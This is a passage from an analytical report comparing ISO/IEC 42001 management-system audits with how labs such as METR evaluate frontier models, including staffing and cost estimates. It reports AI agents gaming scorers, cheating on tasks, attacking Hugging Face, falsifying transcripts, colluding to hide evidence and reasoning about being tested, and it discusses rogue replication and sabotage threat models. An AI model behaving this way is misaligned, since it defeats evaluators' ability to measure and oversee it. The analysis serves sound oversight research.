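Under 42006, an auditor needs university-level education or equivalent training, and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. At least one year of experience must relate to AI systems. She also needs 24 hours of training that includes AI management system audits, and must have recently completed at least ten audit days or three management system audits under the supervision of a more experienced auditor. Most holders of the AAIA credential would probably meet the auditing requirements easily, but some might struggle to show the year of AI work.

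Between them, the members of an audit team must know machine learning methods, data quality, bias, impact assessment and all the controls in Annex A. They must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The team can bring in a technical expert, but she can't act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany her. These criteria would rule out a team of pure generalists, but they don't require anyone to have designed or run a test for dangerous abilities. One year of AI experience is also little preparation for questioning a frontier developer's researchers.

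The rules for team leaders are temporarily looser. A leader should have gained experience in audits run by someone who has already conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Because there were few such people when the standard came out, ISO lets certification bodies substitute three information security audits for up to two years after the year of publication, which seems to mean until the end of 2027. A customer reading a certificate from 2026 therefore can't assume that the team leader had much experience auditing AI.

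Most of the rules on conflicts of interest were already in the general standard, which bars certification bodies from selling management-system consultancy and treats two years as a recognised waiting period before a former consultant may audit an old client. For clients seeking an AI certificate, 42006 extends the ban to advice on AI management, information security, data protection and risk management. A certification body can't act as the client's outside data protection officer, for example. It also can't carry out the client's internal audits, even if it calls them "assessments". It may teach courses that are open to the public if they give only generic information.

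The new standard also prohibits certification bodies from outsourcing audits to other firms, and requires them to hold insurance or an equivalent in proportion to the client's annual revenue. This covers losses from organisational failures under ISO/IEC 42001, not harm caused by a defective product. A small certification body might struggle to get enough cover for a frontier developer with revenue in the billions, which would favour large certification bodies.

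The most concrete addition is a binding annex on audit time. A certification body can divide the days among its auditors, but it can't go below the calculated total. Without this minimum, it could win business by offering a quicker and cheaper audit, which the client might welcome.

### Older certificates and unaccredited ones

Accreditation began before these rules were published. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems*, ANAB launched its accreditation programme for AI certifiers in January 2024 and had 15 applicants. BSI (2024), the British standards organisation, which also certifies companies, announced in December 2024 that the Dutch accreditation body had accredited it, seven months before 42006 appeared. NABCB used the draft of 42006 until the final text came out, so practice differed from country to country.

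Accredited certificates issued before ISO/IEC 42006 still came under the general standard, which required someone other than the auditor to make the decision, barred the certification body from management-system consulting, and required surveillance visits. But no final international standard set a minimum for auditors' experience of AI or for the number of audit days. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, an online reference, dates credible certification to the second half of 2025, after 42006 arrived. That is probably too harsh on careful early certifiers, but a customer had less reason then to assume that two certificates reflected similar audits. The difference should shrink as companies renew, since BSI considers compliance with 42006 necessary for accreditation. A certificate from January 2025 would be due for renewal by January 2028.

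An unaccredited certification body may follow every rule in ISO/IEC 42006, or it may have certified policies that it wrote itself, and no accreditation body would have the authority to object.

### How many days the audit would take

The invented developer's audit time depends on the number of people in scope and the developer's role. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits* gives figures that the firm, which sells audits, attributes to 42006. Part of its table is reproduced here. Sensiba defines an AI "producer" as responsible for the full life cycle of designing, developing, testing and deploying products. The table lists "developer or provider" as a separate role, so "developer" has a narrower meaning there than in the rest of this section.

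| People in scope | Producer | Developer or provider | User | Multiple roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 8 days | 8 days | 16 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Sensiba counts people by the time they spend on relevant work. Assume 110 of the developer's 200 employees work full time to build, test or run its models or manage their risks. Another 40, in IT, security and legal roles, spend half their time supporting this work, which adds 20. Contractors who label data add the equivalent of 20 full-time workers. The remaining 50 employees have no relevant duties. That makes 150 people in scope. Because the developer both produces and uses AI, the audit would take 17.5 auditor days.

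An auditor day is one auditor working for one day, assumed here to be eight hours. The 17.5 days therefore come to 140 hours, or a little under an hour for each person in scope. That time is assumed to cover both stages of the first audit, and it has to include reporting and team discussions as well as the visits.

The time could plausibly be divided into two days for stage 1, two and a half for planning, discussion and writing, and 13 for stage 2, with two auditors each spending six and a half working days at the developer. If they used three of those 13 auditor days for meetings, interviews with managers, the two assessments and the developer's own internal audits, they would have ten left for the controls. If all 38 controls applied, each would get about two hours, in which an auditor would have to read the procedure, talk to the person responsible, examine a few records and note what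 she found.

Two hours may be plenty to confirm that an AI policy exists and that managers have approved it, but it is very little time to decide whether the developer can trace where its training data came from. A good auditor would move time from the policy check to the data check, and the rules let her do so.

The total depends on how the company is classified. Sensiba also allows a company with several roles to base its estimate on the role with the highest figure, which would reduce the audit to 13 days. If the other tasks still took the same time, each control would get a little over an hour, about half as much as before. It's also unclear whether a technical expert's time counts toward the total. The general standard excludes it from the audit's duration, whereas 42006 applies its figures to the audit team and any technical experts on site. If it counts, bringing in a machine-learning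 specialist leaves less time for the auditors.

The developer would also need time for surveillance visits. A common rule of thumb for other management systems is that each year's visits take a third as long as the first audit. If that held here, they would add about six days a year, for a total of 29 days before renewal, including the first audit. Any major nonconformities would add to that.

Audit time grows much more slowly than headcount. In Sensiba's figures, an audit with 175 people in scope takes less than three times as long as one with ten. The figures stop at 175, far below the size of the largest developers. If the pattern holds, auditing even those companies would probably take weeks of auditor time rather than years, especially if they certified only part of the company.

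### Which developers hold the certificate

At least one company known mainly for frontier models has reportedly obtained the certificate, as have parts of several larger technology companies. AI CERTs, which sells training, names Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS announced their certificates within four months of one another. AI Governance Handbook dates Anthropic's to January 2025 and calls it the first, but it probably wasn't, because AI CERTs describes a steady stream of announcements from late 2024.

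These secondary accounts don't reliably show who issued each certificate or what it covers, and the scope could matter a great deal. A certificate for Google Cloud wouldn't necessarily cover the people who train Google's models, and one for Anthropic wouldn't necessarily cover every stage from training to sale. The handbook also lists "IBM Granite" as certified, although Granite is a family of models and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers only the management system behind them. Anyone who needs the details can ask the certification body, which must normally confirm a certificate's status and scope on request.

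There doesn't seem to be a reliable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. CertSearch, the most obvious source, held about 1.1 million of the estimated two million accredited certificates for all standards in 2023. Its data come from accreditation bodies and the firms they accredit, so it would miss certificates issued by unaccredited firms. Counting press releases would probably overcount current certificates, because companies announce new certificates but have little reason to announce lapsed ones.

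### What a customer can conclude

If the hypothetical developer passes, its customers can reasonably believe that it has a system for managing AI risks, that particular people are responsible for the system, and that staff mostly followed it in the cases the auditors sampled. This is useful to know because a developer that can't produce an impact assessment or name the person who approved a release probably has deeper problems.

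The certificate doesn't show that any of the developer's models is safe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the general standard bars companies from using the certification mark in a way that suggests a product has passed. The audit isn't a check of legal compliance either. AIQI Consortium similarly distinguishes the EU AI Act, which concerns the safety of particular AI systems, from ISO/IEC 42001, which deals mainly with an organisation's practices.

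Auditors may come close to testing a model. LRQA includes "functional testing" in stage 2, and uses sampling to test controls that affect product quality. An auditor might, for example, send a few forbidden requests to see whether the developer's filter blocks them as its procedure specifies. Blocked requests would be evidence that the filter is on, but weak evidence of how the model behaves when a skilled attacker spends a week trying to get round the filter.

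One aim of stage 2 is to confirm that the developer follows its own policies, objectives and procedures, so the developer partly decides what counts as good enough. If its policy were to release any model that passed an easy test, and it always ran the test, its records could look excellent. The auditors must also confirm that the developer has identified the controls its risks require, but 42006 doesn't require them to have the expertise to recognise an easy test.

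Defenders of management-system audits make a strong point when they reply that tests of a model alone miss failures in the organisation around it. A test can show that a model refused to help with a cyberattack when tested, but not whether anyone would have delayed the release if it had helped, whether users' reports of harm reach someone who can act on them, or whether an engineer can put an untested version into service. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments of frontier developers rarely examine the organisation.

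A certification audit is reasonably good at finding some of these failures, such as missing records, unclear responsibilities and unanswered complaints. It is less suited to finding what a company wants to hide. The auditors usually agree the dates in advance, and a guide from the company normally accompanies them and may observe the audit on its behalf. An employee who knows that a manager overruled a failed safety test may not mention it in front of a colleague. Even if she does, the public is unlikely to learn of it from the auditors. LRQA, for example, keeps its reports confidential unless the client agrees to release them or the accreditation body requires disclosure.

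The defenders' argument therefore supports examining governance as well as models, and perhaps examining governance more aggressively than certification bodies do now. But it gives little reason to accept the certificate in place of model tests, since a team could spend all 17.5 days at the developer and follow every rule without ever querying the model.

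## How evaluation labs test frontier models

Evaluation labs start with the model itself, which a certification team may never query. Their staff choose a harm they are worried about, build tests for it and try to get the model to do as well as it can on them. No examination covers this work, so evaluators probably learn most of it from colleagues and from the guidance, code and data that labs publish. METR describes its method in enough detail for an outsider to follow each step.

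### Choosing a threat and building the tasks

Evaluators begin by choosing a harm to test for, because a model can be harmless in one respect and dangerous in another. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR considered the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control. Evaluators use the term "threat model" for an account of how such a harm could happen.

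Writing a good threat model takes knowledge of both the harm and current AI systems. A biologist might misjudge how much a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, while a machine-learning engineer might not know which steps are hard. A newcomer can read the developers' safety policies, and METR has published a comparison of twelve of them. But people probably learn to judge which threats are realistic by having experienced colleagues criticise their drafts.

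Evaluators give models small tasks that they can score, because having a model run a whole research department isn't practical. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 such tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all scored by software. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, after inferring the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a trading-strategy testing program run 30 times faster.

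METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. It hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience, gives them generally the same instructions and tools as the model, and averages the times of those who succeed. The original study drew on more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. The researchers had to estimate the times for 21 tasks themselves.

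A task designer needs to program well enough to make the task run and understand experiments well enough to make it fair. Every model looks weak on an impossible task, while a loophole lets a careless model score well. In 2023, METR offered a bounty for task ideas, detailed specifications and well-tested tasks, which gave outsiders a way to learn task design without a job at an evaluation lab.

### Getting access and the model's best performance

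In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably with some safeguards removed. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and answered a questionnaire about key claims.

Each kind of access helps rule out a different mistake. Evaluators with only an early version may test a weaker model than the one customers get. If the safeguards are on, they may mistake a refusal for an inability, and without the chain of thought they may not notice that the model cheated. Evaluators learn what access to request partly from earlier tests where missing access made the results unreliable. They also need colleagues who understand contracts and computer security, since a developer has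 little reason to share an unreleased model with an organisation that can't protect it.

The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. The evaluators connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in many steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they first try the model on a small set of development tasks, choose a suitable scaffold and fix spurious failures. For example, if a model repaired every bug correctly but submitted its answers in the wrong format, the test would measure its formatting unless the evaluators fixed the problem. They keep the main test tasks separate so that they don't tune the setup to the tasks they score.

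Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and evaluators can't detect the problem from the score alone. They therefore need enough engineering experience to tell a model's real limits from faults in the set-up. They can practise on public models with Inspect, which METR (2026) describes as a widely adopted open-source framework developed by the UK AI Security Institute. This practice helps less with an unreleased model, whose interface may behave in ways that nobody outside the developer has seen.

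### Scoring the runs and reading the transcripts

METR runs the model six times on each task, or about a thousand times in total. In theory the runs take a day, but the whole evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to check the results. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at a level that represents human performance.

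An automatic score can be too low because the model reached the limit on how much text it could process, or too high because the model tricked the scoring software. Evaluators therefore examine transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did. At METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before settling the scores.

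Reading transcripts is probably the part of the job closest to conventional auditing, because the reviewer has to decide whether the records support the reported result. A trainee could study MALT, a METR dataset that includes examples of models behaving in ways that undermine evaluations. She would still need experienced reviewers to disagree with about the hard cases, where a shortcut might be either clever or forbidden.

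### The time horizon

METR summarises the scores as a 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. The model is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The formula used by Kwa and colleagues can be written as

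$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *p* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the model's successes and failures, and gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large group of similar ones.

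Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 provides numbers to work with. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For the formula to give 80% at 27 minutes, (27/289)^β must equal 0.25, so β is about 0.58. For a one-hour task, (60/289)^0.58 is about 0.4, and 1 divided by 1.4 gives a 71% chance of success. The same calculation works for other lengths:

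| Time a person needs | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

By the formula, a model with a horizon of nearly five hours should fail about 9% of five-minute tasks. At 99% reliability, its horizon would be six or seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

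The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon also depends on statistical choices. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a later Anthropic model, at 11 hours 59 minutes, but at only 7 hours 11 minutes without the publicly available tasks. For recent models, other reasonable curves gave horizons up to 35% lower. When METR counted Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its record had improved. The model's occasional failures at easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve reached 50% success at a longer task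 length.

METR thinks the choice of tasks matters even more than the choice of curve. The current set has only about 230 tasks, and the resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in each direction. An evaluator who could run the software but didn't understand the statistics might easily report a 10% difference between two models as progress. Statistics is at least a skill that universities already teach and examine, although a degree in it wouldn't show that someone can apply it to AI models.

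### One model, three results

GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different problem because it often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

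| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense because the model didn't do the work, but it might have been able to do it if no shortcut had been available. Counting it as success gives the model credit for an ability that may be dangerous in itself, though finding a loophole isn't the ability the task was meant to measure. Discarding the runs avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

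The highest figure, 270 hours, is so high partly because METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours. If the model passes most of the long tasks, whether or not it cheats, the fitted curve doesn't fall to a 50% success rate until well past the length of the longest one. METR didn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

Two evaluators could therefore start with identical transcripts, publish results that differ by a factor of 24, and perhaps rank the models differently too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 11.3 hours as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and less impressive than Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, whereas 270 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol far ahead of both.

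An agreed scoring rule would solve only part of this problem. Evaluators also have to notice the cheating, and under METR's usual rule, a lab with less careful reviewers would report a longer horizon. METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. To compare results from two evaluation labs, a reader would need to know how each lab scored cheating, how thoroughly it looked for it, and what it told the model.

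METR published all three figures, which let readers see how uncertain the result was. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. METR based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores from OpenAI. The conclusion may well be right, but it relied partly on data from the developer that METR was evaluating.

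### Deciding what the result means and reporting it

Even a reliable time horizon applies only to work that resembles the tasks used to measure it. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while much real work depends on other people and on knowledge of a particular company. In a small experiment on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the code's maintainers. At those ratios, a job that takes a contractor 11.3 hours would take a maintainer about 40 minutes to two and a quarter hours.

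Time horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks, partly because models perceive screens poorly. An evaluator has to know the work to judge whether a result carries over to a new setting, and people mostly learn the work by doing it. Evaluation labs therefore need to hire or consult people from other fields, such as biologists for biological threats.

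The final report should connect the measurement to the threat the evaluation was meant to assess. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. It concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement in terms of both automated research and rogue replication. An evaluator has to explain this kind of judgement clearly enough for a non-specialist to understand, without hiding the range. METR has published notes on how it communicates surprising or nuanced findings, but writers probably learn more when colleagues challenge their drafts.

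An evaluator has to explain who could change its report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says it had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and that it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

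### METR's move towards auditing

METR said early on that it hadn't audited GPT-4 or Claude, and poor access was only part of the reason. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Nobody had formally expected the results to influence whether a model was released, and METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, other evaluators or its own staff could use.

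In October 2025, METR began reviewing developers' arguments as well as testing their models. METR (2025) examined an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, the risk that AI models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for two of its models. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts and judged whether the evidence supported the argument. This was much closer to an audit because METR was checking a developer's claim and the reasons for it. However, METR had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith.

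The next such review, in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of two versions of Anthropic's report and explained how they differed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) sets out Anthropic's case and what Anthropic removed from the public version, then assesses whether the information was adequate and the analysis rigorous. The reviewers found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but thought further analysis would improve the report in places.

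Reviews like these take a different skill from running tests, because the reviewer has to notice what an argument leaves out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. It also draws on METR's research into how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like one Anthropic relied on. A conventional auditor could confirm that the survey took place but might not know that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

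METR then carried out its own risk assessment, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier external evaluations. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", but couldn't have made them very robust. By early November 2026, METR had also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

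Whether this counts as auditing depends on how much confidence the word implies. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called the lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels "the peak of current practices in AI", so METR's work up to then could have reached that level at most. METR itself warned in June that the public shouldn't treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight". METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments and now examines far more than it did in 2023, but it still depends on developers for access.

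### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI agreed to let outside researchers examine how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working as a METR contractor.

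The evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. Their early drafts revealed gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and also had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. They could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved.

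The three investigators couldn't read all the records in six days, so they delegated much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the records, looked for patterns and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

The team found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated were communicating with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They worked together on ways to fool the software that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Some also falsified parts of their own transcripts. The team found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, but all the cases it identified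 were small experiments.

The investigators reported several weaknesses in their method. Their analysis agents missed a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. One described a malicious act without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack, and the team couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

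Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. The magazine considered the study incomplete. That's fair, but the investigators made a serious attempt to find out how much they were missing. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had sent each one, and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Financial auditors use similar checks to find out whether a set of records is complete.

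OpenAI and the team agreed to leave three important questions out of the investigation: whether the agents' behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were effective. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

They also changed the emphasis and tone of the draft after OpenAI commented on it. They stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had affected some of their editorial decisions. An auditor with a legal right to investigate would have less reason to worry about this.

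### One claim, two examiners

Suppose a developer advertises that its model does not deceive users, and asks both a certified ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor and an evaluation lab to check the claim.

The lead auditor would ask what the developer means by "deceive", who approved the claim and which tests support it. She'd also sample records to check that the tests took place, and find out what happens when a user complains that the model lied. If she found no problems, she could conclude that the developer has a procedure for detecting deception and followed it in the cases she sampled. If nobody had ever run a test, she could report that the claim had no support. She might also record a major nonconformity, because the claim is a public commitment.

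A certified auditor who finds a developer's records in perfect order couldn't conclude from them that the model is honest. Suppose the developer's only test was to ask the model whether it deceives people, and it answered "no" every time. The auditor's credential doesn't show that she would recognise how weak that test was.

The evaluation lab would create situations in which the model had something to gain by lying. For example, it might ask the model to run 20 checks on a program, one of them impossible, and see whether the model claimed to have completed all 20. The evaluators would compare the model's answer with its chain of thought and the record of what it did. One confirmed lie would disprove the claim as worded.

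A clean result would not rule out deception. If the lab found none in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 3,000 deceptive conversations in every million. Even that limit assumes that the tests perfectly represented real use, which they probably wouldn't, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI's incident reports described attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

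METR found it somewhat reassuring that this misbehaviour was easy to see. If a later model appeared to behave better, evaluators would have to work out whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests can't establish this, because it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. According to Mother Jones, METR proposed in October 2026 that outside experts should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Even with that access, an evaluation lab couldn't learn from testing the current model whether the developer would test the next one or act on users' complaints.

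Both examiners would have good reason to ask the developer for a narrower claim, such as that the model misreported its own actions in fewer than one in 300 simulated customer-service conversations. The evaluation lab could then repeat the test and judge whether the conversations were realistic. The lead auditor could check that the developer ran the test before every release and stopped making the claim if the rate rose.

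## The evaluation labs' staff, money and access to developers

A small team can run a deception test once, but repeating it before every release at every large developer would take many more evaluators, and the developers would have to give them access each time. Some evaluation organisations grew quickly in 2026, though they started very small.

### Staff and budgets

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, CNBC (2026) reported in October. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy teams. The number of technical staff is the best guide to how many people could run a test or question a developer's researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, is the Redwood Research member of the Hugging Face team, so adding up the labs' staff lists may count some people twice.

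METR's income has jumped. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though the two figures aren't quite comparable because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR lists foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts among its supporters, along with individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office.

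METR refuses money from AI companies and donations from people who work at frontier developers. It does accept free use of the companies' models, which can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, as in the Hugging Face investigation. A developer that disliked METR's findings could make the next study much more expensive by withdrawing this free use.

CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It measures how well models do industry-specific tasks. That helps a bank choose a model, but finding out whether a model deceives its developer is a different job, so most of Vals AI's staff probably shouldn't count towards the supply of frontier auditors.

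The British and American government institutes also test frontier models. But governments set the institutes' priorities, and a customer can't hire them to check a particular claim.

METR doesn't seem to be short of applicants. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" and generous donors for its recent hiring. METR recruited researchers from top PhD programmes, moved some of its best infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs and hired an experienced chief operating officer. Training recruits to lead assessments is probably harder than attracting them, because the experienced staff who would train them are also needed on METR's assessments.

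Each assessment also seems to be taking more work. METR's *Featured Research* lists 11 assessments from 2025, nine of which tested particular models. It lists seven from January to late September 2026, only two of which did. The other five examined developers' risk reports, their monitoring of AI agents, or an incident. METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for detecting misalignment than testing each model at release.

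### Days to test a model

Extra staff are of limited use if developers don't give them enough time. Some testers now get days to study a model before its release, down from weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. A team with four days instead of METR's usual week or two would have to drop some tasks or some checking.

Testers also often share a single connection to the model, and the developer caps how much they can use it. If the cap were 100 runs a day, METR's usual thousand or so runs would take about ten days, not counting the time needed to read transcripts and repair broken tasks.

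Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or about 7% to 15% of METR's contributions in 2024. The benchmark might not last long either, because a flaw is no longer a fair test once someone publishes it.

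Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because developers let evaluators in voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". An evaluation lab that publicly complained about a four-day window might get no access next time.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks evaluators shouldn't concentrate on the period just before release, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test, is a good example. If he's right, evaluators need to start earlier and stay longer, which takes more people.

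### How many evaluators would be enough

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months as a pilot. Those 24 person-months can serve as a rough unit for an estimate.

METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If each developer had four assessments of Apollo's size every year, on different subjects, the twenty assessments would take 480 person-months a year, or 40 people working full time. Four is a reasonable starting assumption because OpenAI signed up four outside organisations in November 2026.

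Evaluators also build tests, negotiate contracts, train recruits and go on holiday, so they can't spend the whole year on assessments. If assessments took up 60% of their time, the same programme would need 67 people. The size of each assessment affects the number of staff needed even more. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, about 1.4 person-months in total, not counting preparation and writing.

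| Developers | Assessments each per year | Person-months per assessment | Share of staff time | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 24 | 100% | 40 |
| 5 | 4 | 24 | 60% | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 24 | 60% | 17 |
| 10 | 4 | 24 | 60% | 133 |
| 5 | 4 | 19.2 (AI saves a fifth) | 60% | 53 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 (AI saves half) | 60% | 33 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.4 | 60% | 4 |

One large assessment a year at each of the five developers looks feasible. METR's 25 technical staff could do all five, although it would be unhealthy for one organisation to judge every developer. Four a year at each developer would be much harder, because they would require 67 evaluators. METR could supply 25, and the other labs would have to find 42 between them. That is a lot for a field in which Apollo describes six people working for four months as an ambitious first step.

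AI could reduce the number of evaluators needed. Suppose reading records takes 40% of the time in an assessment, and AI agents cut that part by three-quarters, saving 30% of the total. If people then spent a tenth of the original time checking the agents' work, the net saving would be 20%, and the programme would need 53 evaluators rather than 67.

A saving of half seems optimistic for now, given the mistakes AI agents made in the Hugging Face investigation. The agents also couldn't replace the interviews with OpenAI's researchers or the negotiations over what to publish. And since developers are running more and more agents, there may be more records to read each year.

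Money looks like less of an obstacle than people, at least for METR. Assuming an evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, 67 evaluators would cost about $33 million a year, which METR's new commitments would cover for about two years. This excludes computing, which could be a large extra cost if developers stopped providing it for free.

Large consultancies could add people faster than the non-profits can. Accenture has a specialist AI business, Faculty, and Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That averages at least $200 million a year each, several times the cost of the 67 evaluators. But Anthropic is a developer and Accenture does business with it, and METR wouldn't take Anthropic's share. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer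 scientist at Brown University, asked in comments to CNBC whether an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report will stop getting work.

### Embedding before the pledges

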